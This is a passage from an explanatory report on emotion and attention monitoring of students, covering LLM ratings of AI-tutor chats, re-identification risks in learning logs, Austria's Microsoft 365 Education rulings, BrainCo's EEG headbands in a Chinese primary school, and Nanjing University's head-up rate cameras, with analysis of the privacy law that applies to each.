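Students who use an AI tutor produce a richer record, because they write to it in their own words. In *Ensembling Large Language Models to Characterize Affective Dynamics in Student-AI Tutor Dialogues*, Zhang, Alghowinem and Breazeal (2025) analysed nearly 17,000 conversational turns between 261 American undergraduates and PyTutor, an AI tutor for programming. They had three general-purpose AI models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, rate the emotion in the conversations, then combined the ratings. In the combined ratings, confusion and curiosity were frequent, frustration was less common, and moods usually passed quickly.

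None of the models had special training for the task. ASSISTments detectors required weeks of work by trained observers, but anyone who has a set of tutoring chats can now have a language model label them. This removes much of the work that used to limit emotion detection to research teams.

Chats also make it harder to separate data that students supply from data that software infers. A student who types "I'm completely lost" has chosen to tell the tutor, and a good tutor should respond, but the student has not necessarily agreed to have their confusion charted over the term. Students may also tell a chatbot about a bad night's sleep or trouble at home, which a log of mathematics answers would not contain. The European Union's ban on inferring emotions in education covers inferences from a person's typing rhythm but not from the text they write, so it doesn't stop a school from analysing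 these chats.

### Why clicks are harder to refuse than a camera

Students can see a camera and ask what it is for, but a sensor-free boredom detector doesn't change how the program looks. The estimate can also be made after the lesson, so a student who checked carefully and found no detector could still get a boredom score the following year.

Refusing is also harder than with a webcam, which a student can cover while carrying on with the homework. A student who wants to withhold clicks and answers has to stop using the program, which means not doing any homework the teacher has set there. This is why a single consent form for "using the platform" doesn't meet the GDPR's requirement of a separate choice for each purpose. A school could offer a real choice by letting families turn off the emotion estimates and still use the program for mathematics. In the United States, schools often consent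 to educational software on parents' behalf, so families may not even receive a form.

In some ways, click logs are still less intrusive than webcams because they don't show a student's bedroom, face or siblings. A school choosing between a webcam detector and a log-based one would usually protect privacy better with the log-based one, but it could also use neither.

### Why removing names may not be enough

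Researchers usually replace students' names with codes before they share logs. This stops a casual reader from looking someone up, but a student can still be identified from the pattern of activity in a detailed log. Suppose a log shows only whether each student worked on each of 20 evenings. There are 2²⁰ possible patterns, or about a million. If all were equally likely, a student in a school of 1,000 would have about a 0.1% chance of sharing a pattern with anyone else. Students have similar habits, so more of them would match in practice, but real logs also record the time of every answer to the second, which makes matches less likely.

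To use this, somebody needs outside information about the student. A classmate may know which week a student was off sick, and a teacher will know who finished the fractions unit first. *De-Identification Is Insufficient to Protect Student Privacy* (Yacobson, Fuhrman and colleagues, 2021) showed that public information can be enough to expose students. The researchers took learning data without names, grouped the students by their patterns of activity, and linked the groups to publicly available information about schools, which revealed sensitive information about the students. A field trip, the example in the paper's subtitle, can reveal quite a lot, because a whole class that stops working on the same day is easy to match to a school calendar.

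Anyone who linked a row in the logs to a student would also see the rest of that row, including any boredom and carelessness scores. Researchers can lower the risk by rounding times to the nearest day, sharing only class totals, or letting others run analyses without giving them a copy of the data. All of these make the logs less useful, since the detectors depend partly on response times.

### The Austrian decisions on Microsoft 365 Education

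In June 2024 an Austrian student, represented by her father and the privacy organisation noyb, complained about the software her school used, Microsoft 365 Education, which includes Word and Teams. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, decided one complaint in October 2025 and a second in January 2026, both largely in the student's favour.

The two decisions were about tracking and transparency, not engagement scoring, and the authority did not find that Microsoft had estimated whether the student was bored or attentive. But they show how hard it can be for a family to find out what school software does with session data.

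The Datenschutzbehörde's October decision, *Bescheid* (2025), lists the data the software held about students, including names, photos, class membership, assignments, records of performance, calendar entries and login data. The software also placed cookies, small files that let a website recognise a browser, without the student's consent and without informing her or her father. Records of her use of the software contained the names of LinkedIn, OpenAI and the advertising company Xandr, and nobody explained why.

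Her father had asked in 2023 for the data held about her, as the GDPR entitles people to do. The school and the education ministry sent general information. Microsoft referred the family to the school side as the operator of the software. But at a hearing in January 2025, the ministry couldn't tell the authority what the cookies were for or explain "business modelling", one of the purposes for which Microsoft used data from schools. The authority got the impression that Microsoft had not told the ministry everything when they negotiated the contract.

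Much of the case turned on who was the "controller", the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to use personal data. A controller has to answer requests like the father's. Microsoft argued that it merely processed data on behalf of schools, through its Irish subsidiary. The authority divided the responsibility as follows:

| Party | Finding | Main order |
|---|---|---|
| School and education ministry | Joint controllers for the use of the software | Give the student full access and information within ten weeks |
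| Microsoft Corporation | Controller for data it uses for its own purposes | Give access, and explain those purposes clearly, within four weeks |
| Local education board | No influence on the software, so not a controller | None; complaint dismissed |

The school had chosen the software and the ministry had made it available, so neither could avoid its duties by saying it lacked access to the data. They were responsible for passing data to Microsoft, but not for what Microsoft did with it for its own purposes. Microsoft was a controller for that use, which included internal reporting, business modelling and fighting fraud. It had published these purposes in a document for Austrian schools, which it later called a marketing paper. The authority did not accept that description, partly because Microsoft had admitted during the proceedings that it used some data for its own business.

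Microsoft also said that it compiled only aggregate statistics, from data that carried codes instead of names. The authority replied that the personal data had to reach Microsoft before anyone could remove the personal details, and that removing them is itself a use of personal data. It wanted a much more concrete explanation from Microsoft, particularly because the student was a child. It also told the school, the ministry and Microsoft to check for data from unnecessary cookies and delete any they found.

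In its decision, the authority objected to the extra tracking, for which it required consent. It saw nothing unlawful in using Microsoft 365 Education where the data served only school purposes.

In its January 2026 decision, the authority found that Microsoft had no legal basis for the tracking cookies and ordered it to stop using unnecessary ones on the student without consent, according to heise online's *Not allowed*. Microsoft had four weeks to comply. It had argued that it needed the cookies for statistics on how many people used the product, but the authority said the statistics weren't necessary either. noyb (2026) reported that Microsoft's documentation described the cookies as analysing behaviour, collecting browser data and serving advertising, and that the school and ministry both said they had not known about them.

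A school that doesn't know about its software's cookies is unlikely to know whether the software also estimates boredom. The student's side could find the cookies by examining her browser, but a boredom score calculated on a company's servers leaves no trace there. A family would depend entirely on the company's answer to a request for access.

Microsoft rejected the criticism both times. Smalley's *Microsoft violated EU law in handling of kids’ data* reports that after the first decision, Microsoft said the product "meets all required data protection standards" and that schools could keep using it in line with the GDPR. Microsoft repeated this in January and said it would decide on its next steps "in due course", according to Windows Central's *Austria’s Microsoft ruling signals a new era of liability for cloud platforms*. It appealed the first decision on 11 November 2025, according to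 noyb's case log, *C079-01 Microsoft Corporation*. noyb had listed no appeal against the second decision by March 2026.

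## Brainwave headbands in a Chinese primary school

In 2019, pupils at Xiaoshun Central Primary School in Jinhua, a city in eastern China, wore headbands that measured their brain activity and estimated how well they were paying attention. BrainCo, which Han Bicheng founded while a doctoral student at Harvard, made the headbands. *China's Efforts to Lead the Way in AI Start in Its Classrooms* (Wang, Shen and Tai, 2019), a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes how the pupils used them in class. They put on the headbands, meditated for two minutes, and then raced simulated rockets on a screen at the front of the room. The higher a pupil's attention score, the higher the rocket flew. The pupils kept the headbands on for the lesson that followed, while software sent alerts to the teacher's computer and produced an analysis at the end.

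Zhang Yiwei, a language teacher, said that pupils answered questions much more loudly with the headbands on. After half a semester, Zhang's class moved up two places in the test rankings of the school's fourth-grade classes. This is weak evidence that the headbands helped, since rankings change anyway and the pupils were also meditating. Zhang added that pupils "feel as if they are being monitored". If that is why they spoke up, a headband without electrodes might have worked just as well.

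### From brain activity to an attention score

An electroencephalogram (EEG) is a recording of the brain's electrical activity. When large numbers of brain cells are active in rhythm, the voltage on the scalp changes by some millionths of a volt. An electrode can measure voltage only relative to another point, so a headband needs at least two electrodes. BrainCo's had three, one on the forehead and two behind the ears. In this kind of layout, the forehead electrode usually supplies the signal and the other two serve as points of comparison.

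The software then has to turn a wavy line into a number. A common method is to measure how strong the signal is at different frequencies. Theta waves (about 4 to 8 cycles per second) and alpha waves (8 to 13) tend to be stronger when people are drowsy or relaxed, and beta waves (13 to 30) when they are alert. In the 1990s, NASA researchers combined the three into an index:

engagement index = beta / (alpha + theta)

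BrainCo has described its algorithm as "inspired by NASA technologies", according to Nardi, Patel and colleagues in *The “Harvard” Startup That Became A “Little Dragon” in China*. The phrase may refer to this formula or to something more elaborate.

Under this formula, blinking can distort the index. If each of the three kinds of wave has a strength of 10, the index is 10/20, or 0.5. The eye carries a small electric charge, and a blink changes the voltage on the forehead, often by more than the brain does. Much of that change is slow enough to be mistaken for theta waves. If it doubles the theta reading, the index drops to 10/30, or 0.33, and the pupil seems to have stopped paying attention. Tense muscles raise the index because they produce fast signals that resemble beta waves, so a child who frowns hard might seem very attentive.

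The 2019 beijingkids article *School Told to Stop Brainwave Monitoring Tech* gave sweat and blinking as reasons to doubt EEG readings taken outside a clinic. Sweat changes the contact between skin and electrode, which makes the voltage drift. Software can filter out many blinks, but this is harder with a single electrode on the forehead than with dozens spread over the head, because there are fewer signals to compare.

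A cognitive neuroscientist told *China Daily* anonymously that a few electrodes were "far from enough", since thinking involves the whole brain (Ma, 2019, *School stops using brain monitors for students*). Two neuroscientists whom Nardi and colleagues cite compared wearable EEG to listening from outside a stadium, where one can hear the crowd cheer but can't make out a conversation. A former BrainCo executive called the idea of getting meaningful brainwaves this way "pseudoscience-y".

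Even with a clean signal, nobody could directly check whether the score was right, and the same is true of webcam detectors. A pupil can also be alert without paying attention to the teacher. For example, a pupil who is thinking hard about that afternoon's football match may score very well.

### A gift from an investor

The school received 50 headbands as a gift from a former pupil, Kong Xiaoxian, who was an investor in BrainCo, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese primary school stops using headbands to study pupils’ concentration levels*. The Irish Times' *Chinese primary school halts trial of device that monitors pupils’ brainwaves* names Kong as a co-founder of BrainCo's Chinese partner company. Ma reports a price of 3,499 yuan ($497) per headband in BrainCo's online shop, so the gift would have cost about 175,000 yuan ($25,000) at retail.

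Yang Zhangpeng, the Chinese company's director of public relations, said that Kong gave the headbands "out of gratitude for his alma mater". That may well be true, but as an investor Kong also had something to gain. The gift gave BrainCo a classroom to try its product in, and Han said openly that the headbands were there for testing. BrainCo also got an endorsement in June 2019, when the school said in a statement that the headbands had "successfully improved efficiency during lessons", according to Sixth Tone's *School Ordered To Ax Brainwave-Detecting Headgear for Students*. However, the school had good reason to speak well of a gift from a successful former pupil.

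Free technology can also escape scrutiny. A school usually has to justify spending $25,000 on a product, but it may never have to ask whether a donated one works. A school that accepts such a gift should at least tell parents about the donor's stake, have someone without a stake judge the results, and agree in writing on who receives the data.

Han said that parents had signed an agreement. A district education official told *The Beijing News* that parents knew about the headbands and had not objected. But the South China Morning Post's *Chinese parents stop school from using brain-monitoring headbands on their kids* reported that the trial ended at the parents' request, because they worried about their children's privacy and well-being. Both accounts could be partly right, since these parents voiced their worries only after foreign media had covered the trial. Parents also disagreed with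 each other. Jiang Junxia, the mother of a sixth-grader, told Wang and colleagues that researchers were welcome to her child's brainwave data if it improved the technology.

A signature by itself would not have made the parents' consent informed, because the people involved in the trial disagreed even afterwards about who had received the data. It is also doubtful that the children were free to refuse, since a pupil who did would presumably have had to sit through the rocket race without taking part.

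### Who saw the scores

Each headband had a light on the front. According to Zhengzhou Evening News (2019), it shone red when the pupil was focused, blue when distracted, and white when the contact was poor or the band was offline. The South China Morning Post's *Can brainwave-monitoring headbands help students focus?* gives a different code, with blue for relaxed, yellow for focused, and red for very focused. Under either code, the whole class could see how focused each pupil supposedly was.

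Accounts of almost everything else conflict:

| Question | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| When did the trial start? | Sixth Tone: September 2019 | Wang and colleagues: the previous December. A teacher, in The Irish Times: about a year before it ended |
| How often did pupils wear the headbands? | A district official, in the South China Morning Post: once a week | BrainCo, in Sixth Tone: once or twice a week, for up to half an hour. Wang and colleagues: many pupils began their lessons by putting them on |
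| Did teachers see individual data? | BrainCo, in the South China Morning Post: no, only averages | Wang and colleagues: software alerted teachers to students' attention levels |
| Did parents see results? | BrainCo, in the South China Morning Post: no | A pupil, in Wang and colleagues: yes, sometimes |
| Where did the data go? | BrainCo, in The Irish Times: only to the school's database | A teacher, in The Irish Times: also to a company server |

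BrainCo's statement that teachers saw only averages is hard to reconcile with the light on each pupil's forehead. Ma reports that, according to the product instructions, the light's colour could show teachers and parents whether a student was focused. Rappler described the same product at Jiangnan Experimental School in Hangzhou, where teachers could use an app to see which pupils were engaged, and a dashboard showed the three most attentive. The Jinhua school may have had a more limited version, but Yang also said it was the only school in China using the headbands at the time, which was wrong unless Jiangnan had already stopped.

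The evidence that parents saw results is more specific than the denial. Yang Zhenxuan, a sixth-grader, told Wang and colleagues that the school sometimes sent reports home, and that when his concentration was low his parents would "roll their eyes" or make him face the wall. He also said his grades had improved. Nobody can tell whether his low scores came from daydreaming or from blinking. *The Beijing News* also reported that parents received some of the data, though a teacher said they didn't get all of it.

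### The suspension and BrainCo's defence

The headbands caused an outcry on Weibo, a Chinese social network, where a related hashtag drew more than 220 million views. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, asked whether a lively child had any right to object when a machine judged them distracted. On 31 October 2019, a week after the *Wall Street Journal* article, the district education authority said it was investigating. According to *Zhengzhou Evening News*, it suspended the headbands and told every school in the district to check its own practices. Officials described the suspension as a response to public concern and continued to defend the trial as voluntary and useful.

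BrainCo said that people had misunderstood the product and that it was meant to train concentration, not to monitor pupils. The training uses neurofeedback, in which wearers see their score, try different ways of raising it, and supposedly learn to concentrate. Han compared the headband to a sports bracelet and said that the data would not leak.

The headbands monitored students, whatever else they did. Neurofeedback requires measuring attention, so measurement alone doesn't prove that the purpose was surveillance. But only the wearer needs to see the score, and an alert on the teacher's computer does nothing to train a child's brain. Max Newlon, the president of BrainCo's American office, had also described the aim as turning teachers' intuition about who is engaged into "a measurable metric".

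### What happened to the data

In September 2025, Hunterbrook Media, a news organisation with an investment affiliate, published an investigation of BrainCo by Nardi and colleagues. The affiliate held no positions related to the article at the time. The investigation mixes documents, interviews and speculation, which deserve different amounts of trust.

In 2019, Han told iResearch, a Chinese market research firm, that BrainCo had EEG data from more than 50,000 people, including over 6,000 students in Latin America, and was using data from its devices to train its models. Han may have exaggerated. The former executive who doubted the headbands said that BrainCo hadn't collected much data. Han also claimed access to a huge EEG database at Harvard, but the university told Hunterbrook it didn't know what database this could be.

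BrainCo told Hunterbrook that all EEG data stays on the user's device and that the app deletes it after each use. The privacy policy for FocusCalm, its consumer headband, matches this account and adds that only the calculated scores go to the company. But another BrainCo policy, which covers all its devices, lists raw EEG data, attention level and location among the data the company collects, so the two policies conflict. Nardi and colleagues also point to instructions for software developers, under which an app receives brain data every half second. This is weaker evidence that BrainCo collects the data, because an app can receive it without sending it to the company.

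Even if BrainCo keeps only scores, it still holds inferred data. The company says that nobody can reconstruct the EEG from a score, but the parents who punished their son did so based on his score, without needing the EEG.

The funding is better documented. China Electronics Corporation, a state-owned company that later came under American sanctions, co-led a $15 million investment in BrainCo in 2017. A Zhejiang provincial government fund announced an investment of 200 million yuan, about $27 million, in 2024. Nardi and colleagues suggest that the brain data could serve state surveillance or military research. They infer this from who invested and from Chinese law, which lets the authorities demand data from companies. They present no evidence that recordings from Jinhua reached the government, or that BrainCo still has them. BrainCo denied any military purpose and called the report "unsubstantiated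 speculation".

BrainCo has also returned to schools. Nardi and colleagues found a government contract to supply headbands as a "cognitive intervention system" for children with special needs in Ningxia, a region in north-western China. These children may find it harder to refuse a headband or to explain that it hurts. Their brain activity may also differ from that of the people whose data trained the software, which would make wrong scores more likely.

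In January 2026 the company launched a medical product for children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Medical Experts* (2026). It combines training software with a single-channel EEG sensor on the forehead, and Chinese regulators have registered both as medical devices. A family choosing a treatment for its child is in a very different position from a class that receives 50 headbands. Registration as a treatment also doesn't show that a teacher can rely on an attention score.

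The outcry did BrainCo no lasting harm. The company now also sells bionic hands and a sleep aid (Constantin, *China's BrainCo bets brain tech is a headband, not surgery*, 2026). It confidentially applied to list its shares in Hong Kong after raising a reported 2 billion yuan ($287 million) (TechNode, *Chinese Neuralink rival BrainCo files for Hong Kong IPO, sources say*, 2026).

### Rules for brain data

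China's one relevant rule at the time, a regulation on children's online information, took effect on 1 October 2019 and so covered only the last month of the trial. It called for encryption and for parents' consent to the collection, transfer and use of the data. China's general personal information law came two years later.

In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. According to a brochure by three national commissions for UNESCO, the recommendation says governments should allow neurotechnology for children for medical purposes and for other well-justified, scientifically proven uses, such as helping students with learning difficulties, but not for improving the performance of healthy children. It also says that schools need oversight and that children must be able to decide without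 even implicit pressure.

The Jinhua trial would have failed this test even if every parent had signed an agreement, because it used an unproven device to make ordinary pupils concentrate better. But the recommendation is not binding, as UN News' *Mind over machine* (2025) explains, so it would have stopped the trial only if Chinese authorities had chosen to apply it. The Ningxia contract and the ADHD product are closer to what the recommendation permits, and the main question would be whether their benefits are scientifically proven.

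Five US states have passed laws on neural data, meaning data from measuring the nervous system. Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* (2026) lists Colorado, California, Connecticut, Montana and Vermont. These laws don't apply in China, but BrainCo also had pilot programs in the United States, which raises the question of how the laws would have affected a similar trial there.

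Colorado's law would probably not have applied to the headbands, which estimated attention. It covers neural data only when someone uses it to identify a person, according to Arnold & Porter's *Neural Data Privacy Regulation* (2025). Connecticut's definition is broader. Companies there may process neural data only if this is reasonably necessary or the consumer expressly consents, according to Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026). BrainCo could have argued that processing EEG data was reasonably necessary because the headband can't work without it. Montana has the most extensive rules, requiring express consent for collection, research use and disclosure. These rules would have put pressure on BrainCo to say where the data was going, which the Jinhua accounts disagree about, but the trial could still have gone ahead with a better consent form.

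It is also unclear how far such laws apply to schools. Collins (2026) explains in *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* that they mostly amend consumer privacy laws and protect people who buy and use the devices. The Jinhua pupils used the headbands but hadn't bought them. The Cambridge School of Weston, a private school that used BrainCo's headbands in a mindfulness programme, is in Massachusetts, which isn't among the five states.

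Stored brain data, like old click logs, may become more revealing over time. In Route Fifty's *States pass privacy laws to protect brain data collected by devices* (2025), Cathy Kipp, who sponsored Colorado's law, asked what people will be able to read from today's data in five years.

These laws also barely cover other systems that estimate attention. Montana's law excludes information derived from the physical effects of brain activity, so it seems not to cover cameras that film a pupil's face. UNESCO's recommendation does cover data such as eye movements and heart rate when someone uses it to infer a mental state.

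## The head-up rate at Nanjing University

In autumn 2026, students at Nanjing University received a notice that a new camera system would record attendance in their courses for a week. A screenshot that then spread online showed that software could also calculate the head-up rate, the share of students in a room whose heads a camera system counts as raised. The headbands in Jinhua gave each pupil a score, but the head-up rate is one figure for the whole room, and students don't have to wear anything to be counted.

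The university had installed the system that summer in 113 shared classrooms on its Xianlin campus. The contract was worth about 31.52 million yuan ($4.5 million), according to Wang Xuanhui's *Nanjing University Responds to the “Smart Classroom” Dispute* (2026), a report for the news site The Paper. The tender specified face detection, face recognition, automatic counting of people and calculation of the head-up rate.

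Then a teacher told a class group chat that the attendance data would directly affect coursework marks. According to Wang, the teacher warned that students could lose their exam results. Shen Bin (2026) wrote in *Why Must a Top University Insist on the Head-Up Rate?* that they could lose the right to sit the exam. Some students told reporters that the university had not asked for their consent, and that they feared the university and its supplier would hold their face data. Cameras counting heads made them uncomfortable even without face recognition.

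### Reading the leaked screen

The screenshot showed three views of a large lecture hall above a row of figures, which China Digital Times' *Translations* (2026) put into English:

| Figure on the screen | Value |
|---|---|
| Students expected | 159 |
| Students present | 95 |
| Students late | 70 |
| Attendance rate | 59.75% |
| Head-up rate | 92.63% |

The attendance rate is 95 divided by 159. The head-up rate of 92.63% matches 88 raised heads among the 95 students present, and no whole number of heads out of 159 gives that percentage. So seven students had their heads down, and the software left the 64 absent students out of the calculation. The rate probably comes from a single count, since an average over the lesson would seldom match a whole number of students so exactly.

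The head-up rate of 92.63% covers only the students who were in the room. Of the 159 expected students, 88, or 55%, were present with their heads up. If the seven students with their heads down had been absent, the rate would have been 100%, so a lecturer's figure can improve when bored students skip the class. The seven may have been asleep, on their phones or taking notes, and the rate doesn't distinguish between these. Many students in the hall had laptops in front of them, so some of the 88 may have been looking at a screen.

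The number of late students is strangely high. If all 70 were among the 95 present, only 25 students arrived on time. That may be correct, or the software may have had the wrong starting time for the class, and no one can tell which from the figures alone.

Nanjing University (2026) said in a statement on 4 November that the image was a personal screenshot from online teaching supervision at its Suzhou campus in May. This is plausible, because builders finished the Xianlin classrooms only in the summer. But it also means that software was already displaying a head-up rate on one of the university's campuses about six months before the dispute, and that teaching supervisors were looking at it. A lecturer can see whether students are looking up, so the figure is more useful to someone who isn't in the room, and it may count against the lecturer as much as the students.

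### From a room to one student

The head-up rate of 92.63% does not identify any student, but to calculate it, the software has to detect each head and classify it as up or not. The software can discard those 95 classifications after adding them up, or keep them. If it keeps them and somebody can match them to names, the university has a record of how each student behaved.

Face recognition software can identify students by comparing each face with stored pictures of those on the course. A seating plan can link each position in the room to a name, and a teacher who knows the class can recognise students in the recording. A promise not to use face recognition doesn't rule out the other two methods.

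The overall rate can sometimes expose one person. If a student leaves the hall, nobody else moves, and the rate goes from 88 out of 95 to 88 out of 94 (93.62%), anyone watching the screen can tell that the student's head was down. This would be hard to notice in a large lecture but easy in a seminar of six. A rate of 0% or 100% also reveals whether each student's head is up or down in a class of any size.

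To carry out the threat to deduct marks, the teacher would have needed to know which 64 students were missing, and an attendance rate of 59.75% doesn't show that. The teacher may have planned to call the roll as well, may have believed that the system could identify students, or may just have wanted a fuller classroom.

### What the university bought and what it says it uses

In its statement, the university denied that attendance would count towards grades. It said it had planned to trial attendance counting this term, as part of its usual mid-term teaching checks, to provide objective data for improving courses. It also said that the system does not collect biometric data or carry out face recognition in teaching "without authorisation", and that it no longer counts the head-up rate because students now learn in more varied ways in class.

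The tender was more ambitious. Time Weekly's *"Students First" Shouldn't Wait Until 31.52 Million Yuan Is Spent* (2026) found the word "face" eight times in the tender's technical requirements and "head-up rate" three times. The requirements included face detection, which finds a face in a picture; face recognition, which identifies whose face it is; a library of facial features; and "liveness" detection, which checks that the camera is filming a real person and not a photograph. Counting heads requires neither the library, which is for recognising people, nor liveness detection, which is normally for stopping someone from signing in with another person's picture.

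The face and head-up functions came with 115 "digital media hosts" at 7,000 yuan each. The hosts cost 805,000 yuan in total, less than 3% of the 31.52 million yuan contract, though several other items also supported face detection or recognition. The university therefore spent far less than the full contract amount on measuring the head-up rate. But the low price is also a problem, because a university can get such functions with equipment it wants anyway, without ever deciding whether it should have them.

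| Matter in dispute | Before the statement | The university's statement | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | The tender asked for it, with a face library | Not in teaching "without authorisation" | Who can authorise it, and for what |
| Head-up rate | The tender asked for it | The system no longer counts it | Whether the Xianlin system ever did, and who can turn it back on |
| Attendance | A notice announced a week of recording | A planned trial, to help improve courses | Whether the trial went ahead, and whether the results include names |
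| Grades | A teacher said attendance would affect them | Untrue | Whether teachers can see the data and use it themselves |
| "Sensitive words" | China Digital Times reported that the system can flag them in class discussions | No mention | Whether anyone has turned this on, and who receives the alerts |

"Without authorisation" is the weakest part of the statement. It could mean that each student must agree, or that a manager must sign a form. The words "in teaching" also leave open what the system may do for campus security. Several commentators made the promise sound firmer than it was. *Why the Public Is So Sensitive about “University Head-Up Rates”* (Ma Xiaolong, 2026) quoted the denial of face recognition without the condition. *Why Do Universities Check the Head-Up Rate?* (Chen Zhiwen, 2026) said that the university would not enable the head-up function, but the university had said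 only that it was not currently counting the rate.

In *Nanjing University's Smart Classrooms Stir Controversy* (2026), Jimu News asked whether "no longer" meant that the system had been counting heads until then. It appears to have been doing so at Suzhou, but the university hasn't said whether it was at Xianlin. Jimu News also asked where the university stores the data.

The National Education Rumour-Refuting Platform's *Do “Smart Classrooms” Violate Students' Privacy?* (2026) defended the university, praising its openness and warning against treating a technical option in a tender as a function in use. It also gave the Suzhou screenshot as an example of how an old picture with a new caption can cause panic. Both warnings are fair. A tender shows what the university wanted to be able to do, but it doesn't prove that the university did it.

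But students can't see which options are on. A camera that records a lecture for revision looks the same as one that counts raised heads, and someone can switch between the two uses without touching the camera. To make its promise believable, the university could remove the functions from the software, delete any stored faces and let an outsider check. Its statement mentions none of these steps.

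### Looking up for the camera

Most critics began by pointing out that a student who looks down may be reading or taking notes, which is also a problem for webcam detectors. Ye Kefei, a blogger whose essay China Digital Times translated, called it "patently absurd" to treat the rate as a measure of attention.

Ye and Shen both expected a worse effect, that students would pretend to pay attention once they knew about the count. Shen noted that the university's motto puts sincerity first and that sitting up straight for marks is the opposite of sincerity. There is some evidence that this already happens elsewhere. Ma Xiaolong cites a 2025 report in the magazine *Southern People Weekly*, whose journalists found that quite a few institutions had set targets for the head-up rate. Students there heard that they had to keep their heads up, whatever else they did, because the cameras were filming.

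Students can easily fake attention, which makes the measure even less reliable. If the seven students in the Suzhou hall had raised their heads and kept daydreaming, the rate would have reached 100% without anyone learning more. A student who takes notes by hand has to look down, and so must either stop writing or accept a lower score. Keeping their heads up is harder for some students, such as one with a neck injury or one who listens best while looking at the desk. As in Jinhua, a school may mistake the effect of being watched for an improvement in learning.

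A head-up rate without names reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. A lecturer whose supervisors see a low rate has a reason to tell the class to look up. The students then have to perform for the lecturer's sake, even though the software has recorded nothing about any individual student.

Another objection was that nobody had asked the students or their teachers. The university answered that experts had reviewed the project and that it had followed the rules for public tenders. Those steps protect public money, but they don't show whether students and teachers agree to the cameras. Ma observed that in such disputes, universities often follow every purchasing rule but skip consultation. In another post translated by China Digital Times, an anonymous writer accepted that there may be good reasons for such a system but thought the university needed the consent of staff and students first.

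### The case for smart classrooms

Most of what the university says it bought is hard to object to. Recordings let students review difficult lectures, and live video lets a class on one campus join a class on another. Even critics mostly accepted these uses. In Beijing Youth Daily's *Smart Classrooms Must Not Become Tools for Classroom Surveillance* (2026), the education researcher Xiong Bingqi also saw a use for data on how students work during the term, because it could make final exams less decisive.

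Xiong complained that universities neglect these uses and keep using the equipment for policing. To teach well with it, lecturers have to redesign their courses, and many still read from old slides. Counting raised heads and full front rows is much easier, and it pleases managers who want to look strict. Xiong added that constant recording could make lecturers less willing to try anything unusual. Software that flags sensitive words would presumably make them more cautious still, since a speaker can't know who will read the alert.

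Chen gave the fullest defence of the demand for head-up rates. More than ten years ago, a well-known supplier demonstrated the function at an education technology exhibition, and the professionals in the audience liked it. A lecturer at a provincial university told Chen that in many classes 80% of students were busy with their phones or other things, and that teaching them was like talking to the air. Chen partly blamed the growth of higher education, from 1.08 million new students in 1998 to 10.75 million in 2025. Many of today's students never learned to study independently, and because almost everyone graduates, they have little reason to start.

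The problem is clearly real, and Chen is right that poor teaching can't explain all of it. But the argument is weakest for a university as selective as Nanjing, and Chen doesn't present evidence that counting heads helps anyone learn. Chen's remedy is to offer more vocational and practical courses to students who don't suit academic ones. The leaked screen doesn't support counting heads either. In that hall, seven students had their heads down and 64 were absent. A roll call would have revealed the absences, which were the bigger problem.

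### How common the measure is

Other universities also have this kind of software. Caixin's *Dispute over Nanjing University's AI Count of Classroom “Head-Up Rates”* (2026) reported that several universities use AI systems to record head-up rates, attendance and how full the front rows are. Neither this article nor the magazine report that Ma cites gives a more exact number. It is even less clear how many universities merely have the function and how many look at the results.

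Some individual cases are better known. According to Time Weekly, China Pharmaceutical University, also in Nanjing, tried face recognition in some classrooms in 2019 to check attendance and discipline. Within days, Lei Chaozi, then head of the education ministry's science and technology department, said such uses needed limits and urged schools to be very careful. In 2024 Nanchang University bought cameras with face recognition to catch students who slept or used their phones in class.

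The software has also become cheap. *Itemised Price List*, from a 2026 tender by Baise Vocational College in southern China, includes classroom software at 13,000 yuan (about $1,900) a set. The college wanted two sets of the software, which reports on student concentration, attendance, sensitive words, how fast the teacher talks and where the teacher walks. The price list doesn't prove that anyone uses these functions, but it suggests that small colleges can now buy what only well-funded ones could consider before.

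### What Chinese law requires

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, covers the Nanjing system. It has stricter rules for sensitive personal information, which includes biometric data such as a stored face template. An organisation must have a specific purpose and a sufficient need to use such information. It must also get separate consent, much as the GDPR requires a separate choice for each purpose.

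For children under 14, all personal information is sensitive, and a parent or other guardian has to consent. This matters little at a university but a great deal at any primary school that buys the same cameras.

The Measures for the Security Management of Face Recognition Technology Applications, in force since June 2025, bar organisations from making face recognition the only way to verify someone if another method is available, according to the Rumour-Refuting Platform. Another method is nearly always available for attendance, because a teacher can call names or students can scan a card. A university that wanted to use face recognition for attendance would therefore have to let students choose another way.

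Time Weekly relies on a broader rule, Article 26 of the 2021 law, which allows cameras and identification devices in public places only when they are needed for public security. The images may be used only for that purpose unless the people in them give separate consent. Measuring attendance or raised heads is not a public security purpose, so on this reading Nanjing University would need each student's separate consent for either count.

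That reading depends on a classroom being a public place, which Time Weekly assumes. The Xianlin rooms are "public classrooms" in the sense that different courses share them, which doesn't mean that anyone can walk in. A university could plausibly argue that a lecture for 159 enrolled students is not a public place.

### Whether counting heads without names escapes the rules

The percentage itself probably falls outside these rules. Nobody can identify a student in a large class from 92.63%, so the figure is not personal information there. The 2025 measures probably don't apply either, because they cover using facial features to identify people, and software can judge the angle of a head without knowing whose it is. European Union law also treats detecting a visible gesture differently from inferring an emotion.

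The video used to calculate the percentage, however, is personal information even if the software deletes it within a second, because classmates and teachers would recognise the people in it. The Austrian data protection authority reasoned similarly about Microsoft's statistics. A university that films students to count their heads must therefore tell them what it is doing, have a legal basis for it, and collect no more than it needs.

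If Article 26 applies, the university needs separate consent whether or not the software recognises anyone, because the article covers ordinary cameras as well as identification devices. If it doesn't apply, the university might not need consent, because the law allows other legal bases, including that the processing is necessary to carry out a legal duty. A public university could say that checking the quality of teaching is part of its duties. It would then have to explain why it needs to know how many heads are up, which would be difficult because it has stopped counting them, saying that students learn in different ways.

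The answer is clearer in a primary school, because video of a nine-year-old is sensitive personal information whatever the software does with it. A school that relied on consent to count raised heads would have to ask the parents, even if it kept only a percentage.

Asking for consent would also be awkward. Time Weekly doubts that consent means much if a university buys the system first and assumes that everyone will agree. If one of the 95 students in a hall refused, the cameras would still film the whole room. The software could leave that student out of the count only if it could identify them, most easily by face recognition. The university could instead keep some seats out of the cameras' view, but then everyone in the hall would see who had refused.

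## Compulsory webcam monitoring in an Indian online course

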